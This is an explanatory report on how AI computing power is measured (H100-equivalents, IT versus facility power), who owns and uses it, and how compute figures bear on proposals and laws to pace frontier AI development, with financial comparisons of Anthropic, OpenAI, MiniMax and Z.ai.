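# How AI computing power is divided among organisations, and how outsiders estimate who has it

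## How AI compute is counted, and why owners and users differ

Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A handful of technology companies own most of the world's AI compute. Some developers of the most capable models own almost none and rent it from those companies. Neither group publishes full figures on how many chips it has or how it uses them, so outsiders estimate the numbers from chip sales, company accounts, electricity figures, contracts and satellite images. Comparing these estimates requires a common unit and a decision about whether to count chips by owner or by user, because the two are often different companies.

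An AI chip does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly the multiplication of large grids of numbers, much faster than an ordinary processor. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei design their own chips, called TPU, Trainium and Ascend respectively. The chips sit in servers, alongside ordinary processors and networking equipment, and a fast network joins many servers into a cluster so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open data on AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that run AI hardware, are close together (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometres) and share a hardware owner or an operator. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one of the largest, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, will cost $32 billion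 and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023.

Developers use this hardware for experiments, training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers train small or partial models to find out which ideas work. In a training run, a cluster adjusts the numbers inside one large model over weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Experiments and training together make up research and development (R&D) compute. A developer can move many of its chips between these uses, so the size of a fleet does not show how much of it goes to R&D and how much to serving customers.

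### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips alone would mislead, since a new model of chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

The divisor is the H100's peak speed. "8-bit" refers to the format in which the chip stores each number. Fewer bits mean less precision but more speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the comparison uses 8-bit speed because the large laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. For chips without an 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead.

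The total for a mixed fleet is the sum of the formula's results for each type of chip. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion operations a second, so each one counts as 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.66, of an H100. An Nvidia GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and a Google TPUv7 as about 2.3. The following example applies these figures to an invented fleet of half a million chips.

| Chip | Number of chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
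|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 300,000 | 0.66 | 197,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 50,000 | 2.53 | 126,500 |
| Google TPUv7 | 50,000 | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| Whole fleet | 500,000 | | about 538,000 |

Trainium2 chips make up 60% of this fleet by number but only 37% by computing power. A company could announce 300,000 of them in a press release, yet they provide less compute than the two smaller batches below them in the table combined.

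The arithmetic is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some multiplications and that most AI work does not use. Its H100 data sheet therefore lists 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the figure that belongs in the formula. The name GB200 is also ambiguous. Epoch AI explains in the methodology for its data-centre database that a GB200 "superchip" holds two GPUs, and that a GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Someone who reports 50,000 GB200s may mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000, though in Epoch AI's experience industry sources usually mean GPUs. The value of 2.5 in the table is for one GPU.

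Some chips have no agreed specification. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) found 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. The chip's 8-bit speed is double its 16-bit speed, so one 910B counts as 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100. For the newer 910C, they found no published 8-bit speed and assumed the same doubling.

### What the unit leaves out

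The H100-equivalent is a ratio of chips' theoretical peak speeds, which no chip sustains for long. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) puts well-tuned AI work at 35 to 50% of peak speed and poorly tuned work at as little as 10 to 20%. Two organisations with 100,000 H100e each could therefore differ by a factor of two or more in how much work they get done, solely because of the quality of their software and networks.

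Memory matters most in inference. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Large models also run across many chips, which must pass results to one another. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, builds an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On the index's agentic workloads, where a model works through long tasks in many steps, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Networking explains part of this difference. With chips of the same generation, groups of 72 GPUs have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of groups of eight.

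The same gap appears in the world total. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit compute. A fleet of new chips can therefore serve far more users than its H100e figure suggests. But the factor of 25 comes from a model of one kind of work, and it would be a mistake to apply it to training.

The choice of number format matters less, because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so the ratio between two chips is much the same at 16 bits as at 8. However, inference increasingly uses 4-bit numbers, and comparisons at 8 or 16 bits leave out the extra speed some newer chips have at 4 bits. United States export rules account for different formats by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits, which gives the H100 a score of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

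Shafiq and Biewer object to all such single figures because chip designs differ in what counts as one operation. They argue that each design needs its own model of what limits it. Memory speed would not work as a replacement either, since Groq's chips have none of the external high-bandwidth memory that analysts track, yet move data about 15 times as fast as an Nvidia B200. Shafiq and Biewer are right about what chips can do, but their approach requires details of software and deployment that companies seldom release, whereas the H100-equivalent requires only the type and number of chips. It remains a usable first measure for a fleet made up mostly of GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, though it suits training better than inference.

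### IT power and facility power

Companies often state the size of a data centre in megawatts without mentioning chips. The power figure can mean at least three things, and how many chips it implies depends on which one the company means.

100,000 GB200 GPUs, each with a rated draw of about 1,200 watts, need 120 megawatts. Working from Nvidia's reference designs, Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 to include the other parts of the servers, which gives 184 megawatts, and then by 1.14 to include the switches and management computers between servers, which gives 209 megawatts. This is the IT power, the peak draw of all the computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40%, so the whole facility needs about 293 megawatts, 2.44 times what the GPUs draw.

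An outsider who mistook the 293 megawatts for IT power would conclude that the site held 140,000 GPUs, which is 40,000 too many. The ratio of facility power to IT power also varies from site to site. In its data-centre methodology, Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness (PUE), and they usually quote it as an average over a year rather than at the peak. The average tends to be lower because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Epoch AI, drawing on a US government-commissioned survey, cites an average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023, against 1.43 for all US data centres. Epoch AI also estimates that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their maximum power on average, which would be 176 to 234 megawatts in the example. The power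 figures in a site's electricity bill and construction permit can therefore both be correct but different, because the bill reflects consumption and the permit reflects capacity.

### Stocks, purchases and rent

A stock is what an organisation has on a given day, and a flow is what it adds over a period. If a company buys 100,000 H100e of chips in one year, 250,000 in the next and 625,000 in the third, its stock is then 975,000 H100e, 64% of it bought in the last year. When growth is this fast, it is easy to confuse an announcement that a company "will have" a million chips with one that it "will buy" a million. The second implies a much bigger fleet if the company already has a large one.

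Figures for the whole industry need the same care, because some measure the flow of new chips and others measure the total stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a longer period that includes a surge of sales in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. That figure is a running total of chips sold or delivered, so it includes chips that are not yet installed and chips that owners have retired. Retired chips make little difference while most of the stock is only a year or two old.

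Spending on AI compute can be capital expenditure or cloud rental, which look alike in headlines. Capital expenditure buys assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's data-centre methodology puts the cost of one gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. Cloud rental buys the use of someone else's chips by the hour.

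At $38 billion a gigawatt, $1 billion of capital expenditure pays for about 26 megawatts of IT power, enough for some 12,600 GB200 GPUs or 32,000 H100e. At about $2 per H100e-hour, $1 billion of rent pays for 57,000 H100e for one year. The renter gets more computing power that year but must pay again for the next, while the owner keeps the chips but must also pay for electricity and staff. It is fairer to compare the renter's bill with the owner's depreciation, the share of the purchase price counted as an expense each year. A data centre that cost $6 billion, depreciated over six years, adds about $1 billion a year to expenses.

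Adding capital expenditure to cloud bills across the industry counts some hardware twice. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, for example, their cost appears in Microsoft's capital expenditure and again, in instalments, in OpenAI's cloud bill.

### Owned and used compute

Chips can likewise appear under two organisations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that a developer rents under the cloud company that supplies them, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts them under the developer. Both counts are valid, but a table that mixed them could count the same chips twice. "Used" here means available for an organisation's own research, training and products, so a rented chip counts even when it is idle.

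Through 2025 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rented almost all their computing power. OpenAI's chips belonged mainly to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's mainly to Amazon and Google. All of these suppliers except CoreWeave are hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners, a group that also includes Meta. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Microsoft itself rents some capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, so there can be an intermediary between a chip's owner and its user. Developers like OpenAI and Anthropic own close to no compute, so the amount they own is almost no guide to what they can do.

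It is not always clear which compute counts as used by an AI developer. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its cloud, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Anthropic pays for the chips behind those sales and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the chips and recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each company's accounting, so it counts this compute for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, and it estimates that the choice changes a developer's total by 10 to 25%. Arguably, this compute should be left out for both, because a developer may not be free to move the chips to research.

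By contrast, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each belong to a company that owns a great many chips, but they get only some of them. Google divides its compute between DeepMind, other internal uses such as search and advertising, and cloud customers, including Anthropic. Meta needs a large part of its chips for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The compute a company owns is therefore a rough upper limit on what its laboratory uses, and outsiders have to estimate the laboratory's share. The limit is rough partly because Meta has also signed contracts to rent compute from Google, CoreWeave and others. Frontier research is also hard to separate from the ordinary business when both run on similar models.

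In the third arrangement, a developer's own corporate group owns the sites. xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, chiefly at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It is now SpaceXAI, part of the rocket company SpaceX. Until the spring of 2026, one could treat the Colossus chips as both owned by the group and used by its laboratory, although outside investors were joint legal owners of some of xAI's data centres.

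These patterns have begun to overlap. By November 2026, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) counted Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the customers for Google's TPUs, and Anthropic was reportedly planning to buy a large number of them outright. SpaceX now rents compute to its competitors. It agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. In May it had rented all of Colossus 1, which holds about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The Anthropic deal left SpaceX's owned compute unchanged but moved the rented capacity from SpaceX's used compute to Anthropic's.

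## Why it matters which organisations have the compute

Governments want to know who has the compute so they know which companies to oversee. Critics of the large technology companies see a handful of firms gaining control of an essential resource, and developers worry about renting from their competitors. Since the autumn of 2026, figures on companies' compute have also had a more practical use, because several proposals to slow AI development would limit what companies do with their chips, and someone would have to check that they comply.

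### Chips are easier to find than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for overseeing AI through its hardware, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute matters because the amount used to train a model is one of the most reliable indicators of what the model will be able to do, and the amount used to run it gives an idea of how many people it reaches. They also argue that governments can act on compute, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count and that sellers can refuse to supply. A chip that one company is using is unavailable to others, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of training data, an algorithm or a finished model can make another at almost no cost.

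Only a few companies make the hardware. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates the manufacturing of the chips. A government that can influence these firms can affect who gets chips almost anywhere. The United States has used this influence since October 2022, through export controls that keep the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, partly credits the controls for democracies' current lead in compute. Critics argued early on that the controls would push China to build its own chips sooner. Others answered that China had been working towards self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022.

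Compute is a better guide to who could have built a powerful model than to how powerful a given model is. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for ability, and that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms and chips improve. A model trained with less compute is not always weaker, partly because of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way, using a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) points out that current rules typically count only the student's own training, although the compute spent on the teacher largely determines what the student can learn.

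Organisations with a lot of compute are not necessarily frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. A government register of large clusters would therefore include many that aren't used for frontier research. Officials could still use it to find out which organisations to ask for information, and for that purpose it matters much less that compute is an imperfect measure of ability.

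### Concentration and power

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, sees the same bottlenecks mainly as a danger. Its guide to compute, written during the chip shortage of 2023, describes how the problem arises through cloud computing. A start-up that cannot afford its own data centre needs credits or a contract from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies have a strong incentive to make leaving difficult. They can then charge more than a competitive market would allow. A failure at one of them can also take down many services at once. Because they have spent heavily on hardware, they benefit when the industry keeps building larger models, even if smaller ones would do. Google said that 70% of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, a figure that AI Now advises readers to treat with some scepticism.

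Universities are further behind than start-ups. AI Now reports that the largest university model used 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. Sastry and colleagues say the gap has drawn professors into companies, which may leave fewer people to train students or to check what companies say about their products. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all set up public computing programmes for AI research. These programmes are meant to reduce the concentration of compute, but they can entrench it. Credits for commercial clouds are quick to arrange but strengthen the largest providers, and AI Now objected that the original American plan would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the same companies.

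Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Concentration helps regulators, since five companies are easier to inspect than five hundred. Sastry and colleagues list the small number of firms in the supply chain among the features that make oversight feasible. They also record objections to the popular idea of requiring a licence to use large amounts of compute, which could keep newcomers out and might let established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a similar worry about the leading companies' plans to slow down together. Karpf agrees that a race between a few unregulated firms is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new rules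 for the industry.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Inspection is cheaper when there are only a few companies to inspect, but it does little to limit their power if inspectors rely on those companies for most of what they know. This is one reason both sides should want estimates of compute from outsiders.

### Renting from a rival

Owners of compute have the most immediate power over developers who rent it. By 2024 most major developers of large models were subsidiaries of a hyperscaler or had a "compute partnership" with one. The companies that rent out compute usually have competing products, as Google and SpaceX do in Anthropic's case. Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders, as Forlini (2026)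 reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Microsoft reportedly did something like putting its own needs first during the 2023 shortage, when it rationed access to its hardware, according to AI Now.

The suppliers do have reasons to treat such a tenant well. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so they would lose money if they denied it chips. Anthropic has also spread its work over several clouds and four makes of chip, and has begun to arrange its own data centres. This is a defence for rich companies, since the software that moves Anthropic's work between different chips took years of investment. A start-up with one cloud contract has nothing comparable.

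A table of used compute may show two developers with a million H100e each, but if one owns its chips and the other rents them from a competitor, the second could lose them when the contract ends.

### Compute in the proposals to slow AI down

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to make their models more capable at a slower rate, so that safety work could keep up. Supporters call this "pacing". A company that slows down will want to know that its rivals are slowing down too, and that autumn's proposals differ mainly in what they would measure to check this.

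*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI R&D, to safety research and to serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and argues for slowing it. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no other chips. An independent count of the company's chips would help with the second check.

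In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that a company use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D, which covers any work that makes models more capable. The share is 64% in their example of a company today. Each company would log every job in GPU-hours, convert these to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, and sort the jobs by purpose. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. They are not very confident in any particular detail.

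Suppose a company declares 1 million H100e and uses the permitted 150,000 for capabilities R&D. If it also uses another 200,000 undeclared H100e for the same purpose, it is really using 350,000. The cap for its full fleet of 1.2 million would be 180,000, so it is using nearly twice what is allowed. To catch this, an auditor has to know the size of the fleet to well within 20%. That is difficult, because how an estimate treats cloud sales can alone change the figure for a developer's compute by 10 to 25%. Physically hiding the chips would be hard, since 200,000 H100e of GB200s need about 165 megawatts of IT power. Renting them through another company would probably be easier.

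A percentage cap also allows more R&D compute as a company's fleet grows. Cutting the R&D share from 64% to 15% reduces a company's R&D compute by a factor of 4.3. If its fleet then grew 3.3 times a year, as the world's stock has, the company would regain its old amount of R&D compute after about 15 months, though it would have far more by then without the cap.

On December 7, 2026, a California state senator introduced a bill, SB 27, that would write such a cap into law from April 2027, at a percentage still to be decided. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they see several ways around it. A company could do its research with models just under the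 10^25 line, or leave the research to a start-up. Each developer could also choose how to measure its operations, so one with many kinds of chip could pick the method and assign the chips to make its R&D share look as small as possible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a limit based on models' perplexity instead of a chip count (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from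 getting more out of the same compute.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers. Models break text into pieces before they process it, and Anthropic's use more pieces per word than OpenAI's. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that this lowers the perplexity per piece and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures in reply to Pachocki's, but notes that they leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could also cheat with a very capable model that predicts ordinary text poorly and so appears weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of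 a model that never uses the letter Z. They think a perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other proposals.

Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days for itself.

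Lifland argues convincingly that enforcing even a rule about days requires a chip count. To confirm that a company is not using a new model in its own research, an auditor has to know how the company is using all of its chips. The same applies to a ban on unapproved training runs. Compute is also part of Amodei's plan for other countries, in which the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

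### What governments have asked to be told

The United States was the first to ask about clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, with network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. In H100s, that is:

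10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500

This uses the chip's 8-bit speed. At 16 bits, reaching the threshold would take about 101,000 H100s. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted that the order left the precision unclear. A company with 70,000 H100s in one building could have argued that it had nothing to report. So could a company with 40,000 in each of three separate data centres, although its total of 120,000 was well over twice the threshold at 8-bit speed.

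The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests. A cluster of 50,500 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed performs that many operations in 29 days, so the order's cluster threshold covered sites that could train a reportable model in about a month. The order also covered some users of compute as well as owners, since cloud companies had to report when a foreign customer rented enough for such a training run. The cluster threshold is low by 2026 standards. About 20,000 GB200s, with 42 megawatts of IT power, would meet it, and Colossus 1 has more than five times the required computing power.

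President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about 15 months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it. Anything companies reported under the order went to the government, not the public. Sastry and colleagues had warned that even reporting to the government was risky, because a file of every company's computing power would be a prime target for spies.

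The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. The cluster described above would reach it in about three days. Most developers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, must also record how much compute and energy the training took and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. These training totals don't show how many chips a developer has, because a developer with 50,000 chips could report the same total for a model as one with 500,000 if it trained for longer.

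A separate EU rule on energy efficiency requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their power and energy use every year, but not how many AI chips they contain. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to publish their compute.

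| Rule | Subject of the reports | Status in December 2026 | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Large clusters and training runs | Revoked | No reports |
| EU AI Act | Training compute of each model | In force | A list of models with systemic risk |
| EU energy-efficiency rules | Power and energy use of data centres | In force | Totals for countries and the EU |
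| California SB 53 | Safety practices of frontier developers | In force | Safety documents, without compute totals |
| California SB 27 | Division of compute between uses | Bill | Each large developer's division, if the bill passes |

The public currently learns more about compute from securities law, which requires companies like Anthropic to tell investors about their largest costs and commitments, than from any of the AI laws in the table. Some companies also volunteer figures. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic began in September 2026 to publish how it divides its compute, and described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, for one week in July, safety work took about 6%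 of the company's R&D compute and research driven by AI itself took about 12%. These percentages don't show how many chips Anthropic was using.

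## What company accounts show about compute intensity

Company accounts report compute in dollars, not chips. They can show how compute-intensive an organisation is, meaning how much compute it has for its size. "Compute-heavy" instead means having a lot of compute in absolute terms. The simplest measure of intensity is compute's share of total spending. Other measures divide compute by staff costs or by the number of researchers.

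### Compute's share of spending

Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which required each to publish a prospectus with detailed accounts. Anthropic had published nothing comparable at the time, so Epoch AI relied on reports in The Information, a technology news site. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the others.

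| $ million | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | January–September 2025 | January–June 2025 |
| Source | The Information | Prospectus | Prospectus |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included under staff | 86 | 48 |
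| Compute's share of total costs | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Compute per dollar of staff cost | at least $2.34 | $3.75 | $2.67 |

Compute took well over half of spending at all three companies, but the amounts differed widely. At an annual rate, MiniMax spent $240 million on compute and Z.ai spent $384 million. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, 28 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai. Someone who knew only that a developer spent 60% of its budget on compute could not tell whether it had a few thousand chips or several hundred thousand. Three companies are also a small sample, and all three train their own large models. A start-up that builds products on another company's model would probably spend a different share of its budget on compute.

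Different measures of compute intensity can rank companies differently. Z.ai spent a larger share of its budget on compute than MiniMax did, but MiniMax spent more on compute for each dollar of staff cost. This is because 27% of MiniMax's costs were neither compute nor staff, compared with 15% of Z.ai's.

Compute spending per dollar of revenue is a worse measure for young companies. It was $1.51 for Anthropic, $3.40 for MiniMax and $7.11 for Z.ai. Z.ai's figure is so high mainly because it had so few sales. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* states that expenses at all three companies were two to three times revenue. That is true of Anthropic, but the article's table puts MiniMax's expenses at about 6 times its revenue and Z.ai's at nearly 12 times.

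Anthropic's column is the least certain. The Information reported that in December 2025 Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. It also reported $4.1 billion of spending on training, all of which Epoch AI counts as R&D compute. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI counts all of that as compute, which is an overestimate if the $2.7 billion includes items such as customer support or payment fees.

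Anthropic's S-1 later made it possible to check these numbers. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, within 2% of the leaked figure. Compute and infrastructure cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months, so Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion would require another $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That falls between the average of about $1.5 billion for the earlier quarters and the roughly $3.4 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026, so the total looks about right, although its division between training and inference is less certain.

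Epoch AI left OpenAI out of the comparison because reports on its finances were less clear. Better figures appeared in June 2026, when Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) described leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats the figures as "reported, not filed", which fits because an auditor has checked them but the public cannot look them up.

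OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, of which it paid $17.2 billion, or 51%, to Microsoft. This percentage is only a rough guide to its compute intensity, because it excludes chips rented from other companies and may include revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, which are not for chips. If all remaining R&D spending and cost of revenue had also gone on compute, the share would have been 80%, which is certainly too high because R&D includes researchers' pay. OpenAI was probably about as compute-intensive as the other three, but the leaked totals are not detailed enough to rank it among them.

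### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, more than the company's entire costs in 2025. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares this with $433 million for all of 2023 and finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. OpenAI still spends more. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, while Anthropic's third-quarter bill is equivalent to just under $40 billion a year.

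Compute's share of Anthropic's costs seems to have fallen as spending on it grew. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs totalled $17.5 billion. Compute made up 56% of costs that quarter and 55% over the first nine months of the year, both well below the 70% in Epoch AI's table.

Much of this fall may be due to accounting. Anthropic also reports an adjusted margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. In the third quarter these contributions included about $2 billion to match donations. Sacra puts the adjusted margin at 15%, which implies adjusted costs of $14.4 billion and a compute share of 68%. Epoch AI's method includes stock-based pay, but The Information's figures may have left it out. The change from 70% to 56% is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic became less compute-intensive.

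Stock-based pay distorts comparisons with staff costs even more. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock. It spent $5.76 on compute per dollar of staff costs with stock included, and about $16 with stock excluded. In the second quarter, the figure with stock included was only about $3. Between the two quarters, compute spending rose by more than three-quarters, while staff costs fell because some option awards had fully vested. A company spreads the cost of an award over the period in which an employee earns it, so the expense can end while the employee stays. The ratio nearly doubled in three months partly for this reason, so it is a weak guide to how the company works.

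A company can also appear more compute-intensive because it paid more for each chip. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was, for example, 50% higher, all of the quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion under multi-year contracts, and compute's share of total costs would have been 52% instead of 56%. Such price differences are also one reason why converting a compute bill into a number of chips gives only a rough answer.

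### Research and inference

The table divides the compute bills between R&D and inference as far as the accounts allow.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | up to $2.65 billion | at least 65% |
| OpenAI, payments to Microsoft only | 2025 | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
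| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | more than half |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's R&D compute figure for 2024 is an Epoch AI estimate. The upper limit for inference that year is OpenAI's entire cost of revenue, assuming it recorded all its inference there. For 2025, Zitron lists OpenAI's payments to Microsoft by accounting category and interprets the R&D payments as mostly training costs. The payments recorded under cost of revenue made up 81% of OpenAI's total for that category, so they cover most of its inference even though they exclude other suppliers.

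Every company spent most of its compute budget on R&D, but a high percentage does not mean that a company does a lot of research. Z.ai's share was 95% because it had few customers to serve, with revenue of only $27 million in half a year. At an annual rate, Anthropic spent 22 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. These gaps are smaller than the gaps in total compute spending because Anthropic spent so much of its budget on serving customers.

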